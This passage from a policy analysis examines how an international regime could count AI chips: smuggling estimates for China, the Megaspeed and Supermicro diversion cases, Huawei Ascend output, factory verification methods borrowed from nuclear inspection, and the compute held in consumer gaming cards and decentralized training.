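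Commerce could also accept periodic audits at the buyer's site instead of a remote mechanism. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so a dishonest company could prepare for each visit. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the point is sound and matches Baker's advice about giving short notice. Audits could still be more useful than remote checks for a future inventory if Commerce made the visits unannounced and had the auditors record every serial number they found. The auditors could then also ask about any older chips the buyer had received at the same site.

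## Tracing smuggled and gray-market chips

A chip maker's sales records list a smuggled chip under a buyer who no longer has it. Despite American export controls, Chinese buyers have been getting restricted chips through a gray market, meaning trade outside the makers' authorized channels. Researchers have rough estimates of how many chips reached China this way but know very little about where those chips are now.

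### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. At the top of the range, most of China's AI computing power would have been smuggled.

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI made a separate estimate for each stage. For the first, it listed a dozen cases from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025. They come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases, one involving servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro and the other involving the Singaporean company Megaspeed, make up nine-tenths of the total.

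Some of these allegations may be false or exaggerated, and nobody has detected all the smuggling. Epoch AI adjusts for both:

smuggled H100e ≈ alleged H100e × share of allegations that are accurate ÷ share of smuggling detected

A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the last term. Suppose three-quarters of the alleged Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips, and all of the others reached China. The total would be 191,000 H100e, or 153,000 after Epoch AI's typical 20% discount for inaccurate reporting.

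| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 191,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 10% | 1,530,000 |

Epoch AI's full supply-side simulation gives 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. It assumes a detection rate with a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, although a note in the same report gives the upper end as 60%. Nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI based its median partly on tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments.

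Tax authorities can estimate how much evasion they miss by auditing taxpayers at random. Checking a random sample of chips from the makers' ledgers would similarly show how many are missing. If 3% of all chips were missing, a sample of 1,000 would turn up about 30 missing chips, give or take 9, which would put the true share between roughly 2% and 4%. Even if some of the missing chips had been scrapped, the range would be far narrower than Epoch AI's, whose upper end is more than five times its lower end.

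Epoch AI estimated smuggling from the buyers' end by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sold. The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times had found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers for 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It then scaled up the result, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers reporters could find. This gives 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

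The two estimates agree, but each range spans about a factor of ten, so they were likely to overlap anyway. Epoch AI combined them by averaging random draws from each, which narrows the range and puts the combined lower limit, 290,000, above that of either estimate. If press coverage biased both estimates in the same direction, the combined range is too narrow, and 180,000 would be a more cautious minimum.

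### Earlier estimates

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Grunewald and Fist wrote the paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended their model to 2025.

| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
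|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

These are medians, so the yearly figures do not add up exactly to the totals. The Epoch AI total is 47% higher in H100e but only 23% higher in chips, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved newer models. The Financial Times described Nvidia's B200 as the most popular chip on the Chinese gray market in mid-2025, which supports that assumption.

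The similar results confirm each other less than they appear to, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from CNAS. Grunewald and Fist did have one separate source, a set of 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. They call these data patchy and likely unreliable. Dealers could have advertised chips they did not have, or several could have advertised the same ones.

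### Megaspeed's missing 50,000

Megaspeed rents out AI chips. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), it was founded in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg reported, in a passage that Epoch AI quotes, that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025. Nvidia's staff had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. So

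136,000 (book inventory) − 86,000 (physical inventory) = 50,000 unaccounted-for chips

This is 37% of what the company imported. If most of the missing chips are Blackwells, as Epoch AI assumes, they come to about 111,000 H100e, nearly twice the significant quantity of 63,000.

The gap gives investigators good reason to ask questions, but it does not prove that anyone smuggled the chips. If Nvidia finished its count before the last imports arrived, some chips may have been in crates. Megaspeed could have sold others lawfully or kept them at a site that Nvidia did not visit. The two figures may also use different units, since Nvidia has sometimes counted each Blackwell as two GPUs. For example, a hypothetical company with 36,000 Hoppers and 50,000 Blackwells would have 86,000 GPUs on one list and 136,000 on the other. A list of serial numbers would show within a day whether different units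 explain the gap. If the chips did leave, they did not necessarily go to China. Epoch AI's model allows for anything from none to all 50,000 having gone there.

Governments have since investigated Megaspeed without settling whether chips were diverted. Singapore's police concluded in February 2026 that they had too little evidence to charge its former chief executive, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). In November, the US Justice Department confirmed a criminal investigation, and the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist. Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion, but its rule does not state that any diversion occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Malaysia is checking whether Megaspeed's subsidiary there re-exported its imports,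 according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could explain the gap if the firm matches serial numbers to Nvidia's ledger and lets inspectors check a sample. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reported on December 3 that the data center operator DayOne was ending its relationship with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary because of the blacklisting. Any Megaspeed chips in DayOne's buildings would then have to move while investigators would want them to stay put, so the firm may have to work quickly.

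### The Supermicro indictment

The Supermicro case has gone further in court. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges in March 2026 against a co-founder of the company, a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. Prosecutors allege the three men directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and diverted "massive quantities" to China. The only amount they specify for the diverted servers is at least $510 million, over a few weeks in spring 2025.

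Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) that the co-founder has pleaded not guilty, the manager has not appeared in court, and Supermicro is not a defendant.

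Sun's plea establishes his guilt, but not how many chips reached China. Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into 141,000 H100e and assumes that at least half of those chips reached China. At the same price, the $510 million would equal about 29,000 H100e. At a 25% detection rate, the difference of 112,000 H100e would change the estimate for all smuggling by several hundred thousand H100e.

Prosecutors say the group also filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas and moved serial number stickers onto some of them, first for an audit by Supermicro and later for a visit by Commerce officials. An inspector who only counted boxes and read labels could have found nothing missing. Inspectors should switch on the servers they sample and read the identity stored in each chip.

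### Finding the present holder

Indictments mostly describe how chips left the supply chain. A regime also has to identify who has the chips now, which Chinese records sometimes show. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that uses public records to investigate illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through other Asian countries between 2023 and 2025.

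At around $30,000 a chip, the shipments and purchases together come to roughly 500 chips, or about 0.1% of Epoch AI's estimate of the number smuggled. C4ADS considers its figures almost certainly too low, because it counted only chips the documents mention explicitly. But an inspector could act on its findings immediately. For example, C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* identifies the state institute that bought four A100s and the supplier that sold them.

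A recent case shows how several records can be combined to trace hardware. Chinese loan filings listed an Nvidia rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs (about 180 H100e) at a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder. Bloomberg used the serial number and a public warranty database to trace the rack to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. Gigabyte said it had shipped the rack as a sample, under license, to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). Nobody has publicly explained how the rack got to Shanghai, and Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent it.

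Reporters found this rack because its owner had pledged it as collateral for a loan. A regime with access to bank, insurance and warranty records could search them for every missing serial number. This would probably work best for finding chips held by companies that use them as ordinary business assets, and worst for finding those in a secret government project that needs no loans.

### Rented chips are not smuggled chips

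Chinese companies also use chips that never enter China. Asia Times, citing The New York Times, reports that the California server maker Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, and that its servers there ultimately served customers including ByteDance and Alibaba. Epoch AI leaves such chips out of its smuggling estimate. An inventory shouldn't count them as smuggled either, because inspectors can still count a rented chip in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government can order the operator to cut off a customer.

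The categories can overlap. The Wall Street Journal reported that some Aivres servers went on to China after reaching Southeast Asia, so counting a rental company's chips once is not enough. Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026 that it would require cloud companies outside the United States to use its location-checking software. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) puts the accuracy of this kind of check at about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from Shanghai but not to tell neighboring data centers apart. The software covers just over 100,000 GPUs so far, less than 2% of the Hoppers and Blackwells that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025. Its signed reports work only on Blackwell and newer chips.

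### What a regime could learn that enforcers cannot

American officials have few ways to follow a chip into China. Grunewald and Fist count six US export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly prevent them from investigating inside China. Governments along the route see only their own part of it. Singapore's investigation of servers sent to Malaysia began with an anonymous tip, according to The Star's *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia* (2025). In the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam*, the minister said that Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders" and had asked the United States and Malaysia for records.

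If China joined a regime, its government could order every holder to register and could inspect the dealers' records. If Epoch AI is right that perhaps a hundred dealers handled most of the trade, investigators could learn more from those records than from searching thousands of server rooms. Independent repair shops would also help, because owners of smuggled chips have good reason not to send them back to Nvidia, and these shops may have the only record of where a chip went later.

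Holders would be more willing to declare their chips under an amnesty. Selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China, so a Chinese company has less to fear from its own police than from American sanctions or the loss of its suppliers. The United States would have to promise not to prosecute or blacklist anyone on the basis of a declaration, and China would have to waive any penalties for false customs papers. The amnesty would need a deadline, after which holding an undeclared chip would be a violation wherever it came from.

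The hard choice is whether to pardon the dealers and organizers too. Doing so would reward people who made large profits from breaking the law and could undermine cases such as Supermicro's, but excluding them would give them a reason to destroy the records investigators most want. One compromise is to pardon dealers only if they hand over complete records, which investigators could check against their customers' declarations.

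An amnesty would do little to persuade someone who wants the chips for a secret training run, but rewards for informants might help find those chips. Grunewald and Fist recommend a reward program modeled on the one at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and a regime could offer similar rewards to technicians and accountants in any member country.

The declarations would also provide the first direct evidence of how often investigators detect smuggled chips. If investigators already knew about 20,000 of the first 100,000 smuggled chips that holders declared, the detection rate for that group would be 20%. The rate for undeclared chips would probably be lower.

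### If the receiving state would rather not declare

China might prefer not to disclose its smuggled chips, because a full declaration would expose which companies and institutes had used them and give up a reserve that no foreign government can currently locate. A partial declaration would be hard to challenge using outside estimates alone. If the true number were 660,000 H100e and China declared 400,000, the declaration would fall well within Epoch AI's range, and the undeclared 260,000 would be about four significant quantities.

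A better test would match the declaration to the makers' ledgers, since each serial number China declared would account for one missing chip. If 50,000 chips were missing in Southeast Asia and 30,000 of them appeared in China's declaration, 20,000 would still be unaccounted for. China could say that those chips had broken or gone to another country, and without proof of destruction the two governments might never settle the dispute.

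The United States should not show China its list of missing chips before China declares its own chips. If China saw the list, it could declare only the chips on it and secretly keep any others whose disappearance a foreign company was still covering up. If China didn't know which chips the United States had already traced, it would risk being caught for any chip it left out.

A purely American regime would probably get no declaration from China. It could still compile a good list of serial numbers for chips that had gone missing in other countries, but it would have to find the chips through intelligence, informants and occasional loan filings.

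## Chips made outside foreign sales records

A smuggled Nvidia chip appears in an American company's sales records. But when Chinese firms fabricate and package an Ascend chip for Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, and Huawei installs it in its own data center, every record of the chip stays in China. There may not even be a Chinese sales invoice, since Huawei hasn't sold the chip.

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, produces most of the silicon, and CXMT is the country's largest memory maker. Other Chinese designers include Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba. Cambricon's chips are the easiest to count because the company is listed in Shanghai and, unlike Huawei, publishes how many it makes and sells. Its annual report shows that it made 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025 and sold 117,436. After removing small, cheap chips, Epoch AI estimates that about 110,000 were AI chips,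 or roughly 29,000 H100e.

### Parts bought abroad

Huawei built many of the existing Ascends with parts from Taiwan and South Korea, so those chips did leave foreign records. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. A die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Each Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip of 2025, has two dies, so the TSMC dies would be enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs.

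Chinese buyers also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), mostly from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between December 2024, when the United States announced controls, and the date the controls took effect. At eight stacks per chip, 13 million would supply 1.6 million 910Cs. Sales records from TSMC and Samsung could therefore set an upper limit on this part of China's stock, even though the buyers they list were often intermediaries.

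How much of the memory is left is much less certain. Epoch AI works it out as a balance:

| | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Stockpiled in China before the controls | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's share, assumed to be 80% | 10.4 million |
| Used in 300,000 Ascend 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, with a fifth lost in packaging | −7.6 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

That is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. If Huawei's share was 90%, 4.1 million stacks would remain, enough for 410,000 chips. Raising the assumed share by ten points adds about 100,000 H100e because the remainder is a small difference between large numbers, as in the American plutonium balance.

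Epoch AI then adds enough memory for another 150,000 chips, on the theory that HBM smuggled in 2025 let Huawei save some of its stockpile. It infers the smuggling from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors and calls this part of the estimate highly speculative.

A register of finished chips would miss unassembled parts. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs, but expected Huawei to ship only 805,000 Ascends because it lacked memory for more. The spare dies don't count as AI chips under any of the proposed definitions, yet Huawei could turn them into AI chips within months if it got the memory. A first declaration should cover dies and memory stacks as well as finished chips.

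### How many Ascends?

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 chips, according to the US Commerce Department, to the 805,000 that Patel and colleagues projected. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce figure may cover only chips made entirely in China, in which case both figures could be right. Epoch AI estimates about 800,000 chips, or 530,000 H100e.

The forecasts for 2026 differ even more:

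| Source | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 chips using only Chinese HBM |
| Huawei's plans, as reported by unnamed sources | Up to 1.6 million dies |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million chips (880,000 H100e) |

Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports plans for 1.6 million dies, including dies Huawei already had in its inventory. If most of the 1.6 million go into two-die chips, they would make only about 800,000 chips, which may be about half of Epoch AI's figure even though the two totals look close.

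The forecast by Patel and colleagues was low because they thought Huawei could not make even a million chips without more foreign HBM. Huawei instead designed the Ascend 950PR, which probably avoids that limit by using slower memory of the kind found in phones and laptops. Half of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate are 950PRs. The chip suits only some AI work, but it performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100.

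The rest of Epoch AI's estimate consists of 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 units of the 950DT, a version of the same chip with faster memory. Epoch AI thinks 240,000 of the 950DTs use Chinese HBM and the other 80,000 use smuggled HBM. However, *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. Either Huawei has made fewer 950DTs than Epoch AI thinks, or more of their memory came from an unknown source.

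Epoch AI's figures for 2024, 2025 and 2026 add up to about 1.6 million H100e of Ascend chips by the end of this year, or 25 times the significant quantity of 63,000 H100e. A 20% error in that total would be about five significant quantities.

American export policy will affect how much of China's future chip stock is hard to count. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Those chips would be easier to count than chips made in China because they would appear in foreign sales records.

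### Working forward from the factory

An outsider can also estimate output from what a factory is able to make:

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield × packaging success rate ÷ dies per chip

Analysts estimate a factory's wafer output from the machines it has installed and how many wafers those machines can process in a month. Patel and colleagues put the output of SMIC's advanced production lines at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and call this estimate conservative. They do not know how SMIC will divide those wafers among products. Tom's Hardware points out in *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* that Huawei's AI chips compete for the same wafers with phone processors and Cambricon's AI chips.

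Yield is the share of dies that work, and it falls quickly as dies get larger. If defects land at random,

yield = e<sup>−(defects per cm² × die area in cm²)</sup>

In an example from Epoch AI, a phone chip of 137 square millimeters has a 70% yield. At the same defect rate, a die of 800 square millimeters would have a yield of 12%. The same calculation gives about 18% for the Ascend 910C's dies, which are around 665 square millimeters, and 35% for the Ascend 950's, which are around 400. The higher yield is probably why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller.

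About 143 dies of 400 square millimeters fit on a standard wafer. Suppose SMIC gives Huawei a tenth of its advanced wafers for the Ascend 950, and 80% of the chips survive packaging:

| | 30% yield | 60% yield |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers in a year | 72,000 | 72,000 |
| Dies printed | 10.3 million | 10.3 million |
| Working dies | 3.1 million | 6.2 million |
| Finished chips | 1.24 million | 2.47 million |
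| H100e, at 0.5 each | 620,000 | 1.24 million |

Yield alone changes the estimate by 620,000 H100e, or about ten significant quantities. If Huawei's share of the wafers could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, the range widens to 0.6–4.9 million chips.

Huawei can't finish more chips than its memory supply and packaging lines allow, which rules out the top of that range. If it has memory for only 1.5 million chips, a 60% yield would leave it with unused dies for another million. But the limit is also an estimate, because analysts have to guess CXMT's yield to work out how much HBM it can make.

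Partly finished chips would also complicate a regime's first inventory. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from the start of its wafer to the finished package, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. At a steady 1.5 million chips a year, about a million would be partly finished at any time.

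### Physical traces of past production

Nuclear inspectors can check a country's past output without relying on its records. In *Nuclear Archaeology*, Fetter (1993) proposed measuring the plant itself, because he worried that people who knew it well could invent a consistent false history and alter computer files without leaving a trace.

Many reactors that made plutonium for weapons hold their fuel inside a large stack of graphite. Neutrons turn some of the uranium in the fuel into plutonium, and they also change some of the impurities in the graphite. Operators replace the fuel many times, but most of the graphite stays in place. Inspectors can measure how many impurity atoms have changed in samples of the graphite. From that they can work out how many neutrons passed through it over the reactor's life, and so roughly how much plutonium the reactor made. Fetter expected this estimate to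 be accurate to about 10%.

*Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2002) describes a blind test on a power reactor at Trawsfynydd in Wales. The team took 90 samples and had details of how the reactor had run, but not its plutonium records. They estimated that it had produced 3.63 tonnes of plutonium, with a standard error of 5.2%. The operator's records differed by 0.3%, which was partly luck given the standard error. The method can work without a detailed operating history, though Gesh (2004), in *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method*, notes that having one reduces the uncertainty.

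*Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) reports that uranium enrichment still has no established equivalent, and proposes looking for radiation damage in plastic parts of the enrichment equipment.

A chip factory seems to have nothing as good as the graphite. Its machines have no permanent part that every wafer changes in a measurable way, and technicians replace the parts that wear out. The machines' own logs are probably the best substitute. A lithography machine, which prints the circuit pattern, counts the wafers it exposes, and many of the other machines that handle the same wafer also keep counts. The logs are computer files, so Fetter's warning applies, but a forger would have to make all of them agree. Foreign companies that serviced the machines may also have old readings.

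Purchases of chemicals and electricity would show roughly how busy the factory was, but not what it made. Similarly, Fetter explains that the number of neutrons can't show whether a reactor made plutonium or tritium, another weapons material. In a chip factory, 10,000 wafers could have become phone processors or Ascends. Records of the photomasks, the stencils that carry each chip's design, would help distinguish them.

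Counting scrapped dies could reveal a falsely reported yield. In the worked example, a 30% yield would leave 7.2 million bad dies and a 60% yield would leave 4.1 million. If SMIC reported 30% when the true yield was 60%, it would have about 3 million fewer bad dies than its report implied. This check only works if the factory kept its bad dies, and for past production it probably didn't.

Finished chips also provide evidence. Someone who took apart a 910C found TSMC dies and Korean memory, which shows where the parts came from but not how many chips exist. Serial numbers might show how many there are. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. If Huawei numbered its chips in order and inspectors read the serial numbers of 100 chips chosen at random, the total would probably be about 1% above the highest number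 they saw. To prevent this, a company could number future chips at random, but changing the numbers in chips its customers already have would be much harder.

### Checking against a data center

Researchers can also test a production estimate by looking for the chips where they are running. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centers for Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units in satellite images and estimated how much heat the units could remove, to work out the power capacity of the computers inside. Four buildings had dense cooling, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. One zone of near-identical buildings had so few cooling towers that Cottier and Bye thought it unlikely to hold AI chips.

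They also looked for signs that the buildings were running, such as water vapor above a cooling tower and colored smears in the images where fans were turning. Three of the four buildings appeared to be in use by August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts those three at about 170 megawatts, after allowing for empty racks. Cottier and Bye estimate that the three buildings hold 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

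This is consistent with the production estimates, since the site would take only about 11% of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March. But it is only partly an independent check. The satellite images show how much power the buildings can use, and Cottier and Bye inferred which chips were inside from Epoch AI's own estimates of Huawei's sales, so an error in those estimates would also make the site estimate wrong.

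The study also provides little information about the other 89%. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Even if each of the three had 105,000 910Cs, two-thirds of the 910Cs would still be somewhere else. This kind of survey can set only a minimum for Huawei's output, since the other chips could be in smaller buildings or storage.

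### The same problem seen from Beijing

China would have its own reasons for doubt, since it would have to rely on the records of American designers and their suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100e in 2026. An unrecorded transfer of 4% of that to an American intelligence agency would exceed Huawei's entire output for the year.

Comparing these companies' ledgers would reassure China less than it would the United States, because South Korea is an American ally and Taiwan depends on American support. Chinese officials would have to consider that all three governments might have agreed on what to leave out. A government could also classify an order and forbid the company to tell inspectors about it.

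Chinese analysts could study American data centers from satellite images, as Cottier and Bye did with Horinger. The largest ones would be easier to study, such as Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity. A secret cluster of 63,000 H100e would be much smaller.

The obvious bargain is for China to admit foreign inspectors to SMIC and CXMT in exchange for sending its own to TSMC and the Korean memory plants. Taiwan complicates this because Beijing doesn't recognize its government, and TSMC's methods are the ones Chinese chipmakers would most like to learn. Inspectors from neutral countries could instead count wafers and finished chips as they leave TSMC's plants, without seeing how TSMC makes them.

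### What access would add

Inspectors with access to SMIC's logs could look up the number of wafers, Huawei's share of them and the yield instead of guessing. They could follow each batch from SMIC to the packaging firm, match it with the memory that arrived there, and check that the finished chips reached the data centers that declared them. They could also interview engineers separately. Engineers who spent a year trying to improve a yield would probably remember it, and coaching dozens of them to give the same false number would be difficult.

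However, Patel and colleagues report that Huawei wants to own every stage of production, including dies, memory and packaging, and is equipping its own factories. If it succeeds, the inspectors could end up checking Huawei's records only against other Huawei records.

Even slight underreporting at a known factory could matter. At a 30% yield, one significant quantity would take about 600 wafers a month for a year, which is 1% of SMIC's advanced capacity. At a 60% yield, it would take half that. SMIC could write the wafers off as failures or record them as phone chips. Inspectors at the factory would have a good chance of noticing this in future, because they could watch the wafers and test the rejects themselves. To check production from 2024 and 2025, they would have only the logs, the engineers' memories and any remaining scrap.

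A secret production line would have no logs to compare, so inspectors would have to find the building or notice that its equipment was missing. Tracking the equipment is more promising, because a Chinese chip factory still needs many machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and their makers know how many they sold to China. Inspectors could compare those sales with the machines they find, much as they would for Nvidia's chips. The sales list would be long and partly misleading, since Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024 and Patel and colleagues describe a growing network of shell companies around it. Huawei has also set up its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines, and a line built with those copies would not appear in foreign sales records.

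## Gaming cards and personal computers

A complete register of AI chips would leave out the graphics cards in people's homes. These cards outnumber AI chips several times over, and shops sell them without recording who buys them. Whether a regime should count them depends on whether their combined computing power is enough to be dangerous.

### How many cards there are

Jon Peddie Research, a firm that tracks the graphics market, publishes shipments of desktop cards every quarter. From January 2025 to September 2026 they come to

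9.2 + 11.6 + 12.0 + 11.5 + 11.8 + 12.5 + 11.2 ≈ 80 million cards

The first figure is based on GraphicSpeak's *JPR releases its Q1’26 AIB report*, which says shipments in early 2026 were 28.3% higher than a year earlier. Gaming laptops would add more.

The number of desktop cards of all ages is less certain. Jon Peddie Research's *Global add-in board market $8.8 billion in Q3’25* (2025) forecast that 152 million would be in use at the end of 2029. Two quarterly reports later, the forecast for the same date had risen to 183 million.

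These totals do not show how many cards are high-end. The best-known hardware survey, Valve's survey of users of its Steam game store, gives each model's share among participants. Turning those shares into a world total requires guessing how many computers the participants represent.

Fortunately, the split matters less than one might expect. An RTX 4090 counts as 0.33 H100e on paper, and MIRI's low figure for ordinary gaming hardware is about 0.1. For the 80 million recent cards:

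| Share that are high-end | H100e in high-end cards | H100e in the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 million | 7.6 million | 8.9 million |
| 10% | 2.6 million | 7.2 million | 9.8 million |
| 20% | 5.3 million | 6.4 million | 11.7 million |

So the recent cards add up to something like 9 to 12 million H100e, perhaps a quarter as much as all AI chips. That is at least 140 significant quantities of 63,000 H100e each, which would be alarming if anyone could use the cards together.

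### One gaming card against one H100

Nvidia's RTX 5090 was the top gaming card of the 2025 generation. By Nvidia's specifications:

| | RTX 5090 | H100 | H100's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 0.84×10<sup>15</sup> | 1.98×10<sup>15</sup> | 2.4 times |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB | 2.5 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 1.9 times |
| Links to other chips | 128 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 7 times |
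| Maximum power | 575 W | 700 W | (uses 1.2 times as much) |

The 5090 nominally has 0.42 of an H100's arithmetic speed, but closer to 0.21 for training, because its speed halves when it adds up results at 32-bit precision, as training usually requires. The largest gap is in the connections between chips, since an H100 has dedicated links to its neighbors while the 5090 has to use the computer's ordinary expansion slot.

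*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that data center GPUs would train large models about three times faster than gaming cards in 2025, and about five times faster by 2035. But high-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much, so they offer three to six times more theoretical computing power per dollar. This price advantage matters to someone buying cards for a data center, but means little to someone trying to use the cards that people already have at home.

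### Why scattered cards train slowly

In the simplest setup, every machine has its own copy of the model, and the machines combine their corrections to the weights after each batch of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean over home connections, which typically upload about 60 million bits per second. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters (another word for weights), so one exchange of corrections would take

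2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

The run needed about 235,000 exchanges, so it would last some 5,000 years.

Memory is the other obstacle. Training needs roughly 16 bytes for each parameter, because the machine has to store corrections and running averages as well as the weights. A 32-gigabyte card therefore has room for a model of 2 billion parameters. Holding a single copy of DeepSeek-V3 during training would take more than 300 such cards.

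Researchers have relaxed both limits. In DiLoCo, published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before combining it with the others. In tests, waiting as many as 500 steps between exchanges, which cuts traffic 500-fold, caused only a small loss in performance. Later versions send part of the update while training continues, or round the numbers to a few bits. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) introduces SparseLoCo, which sends only the largest changes and saves the rest for later rounds.

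These savings make training less efficient, because the copies diverge between exchanges. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. If that pattern continued to 10,000 sites, a scale nobody has tested, the run would need about six times as many FLOP as it would in one data center.

Small cards require splitting the model itself, so that each machine holds only a few layers. The machines then have to pass results to each other at every step. Larger models suit this approach better, because computation grows faster than communication. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) proposes giving each piece of the model its own local training objective, so that ordinary machines could train the pieces more independently. If this worked for large models, networks of small contributors could train them, but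 that is still very uncertain.

### The largest decentralized runs

| Run | Parameters | Hardware | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s in 14 groups | 6×10<sup>22</sup> |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 contributors at once, with at least 8 B200s expected from each | 4.8×10<sup>23</sup> |
| Orion-100B (2026, stopped early) | 100 billion | 48 A100s in 5 data centers | 7×10<sup>20</sup> |
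| Grok 4, for comparison | Undisclosed | Conventional data center | 5×10<sup>26</sup> |

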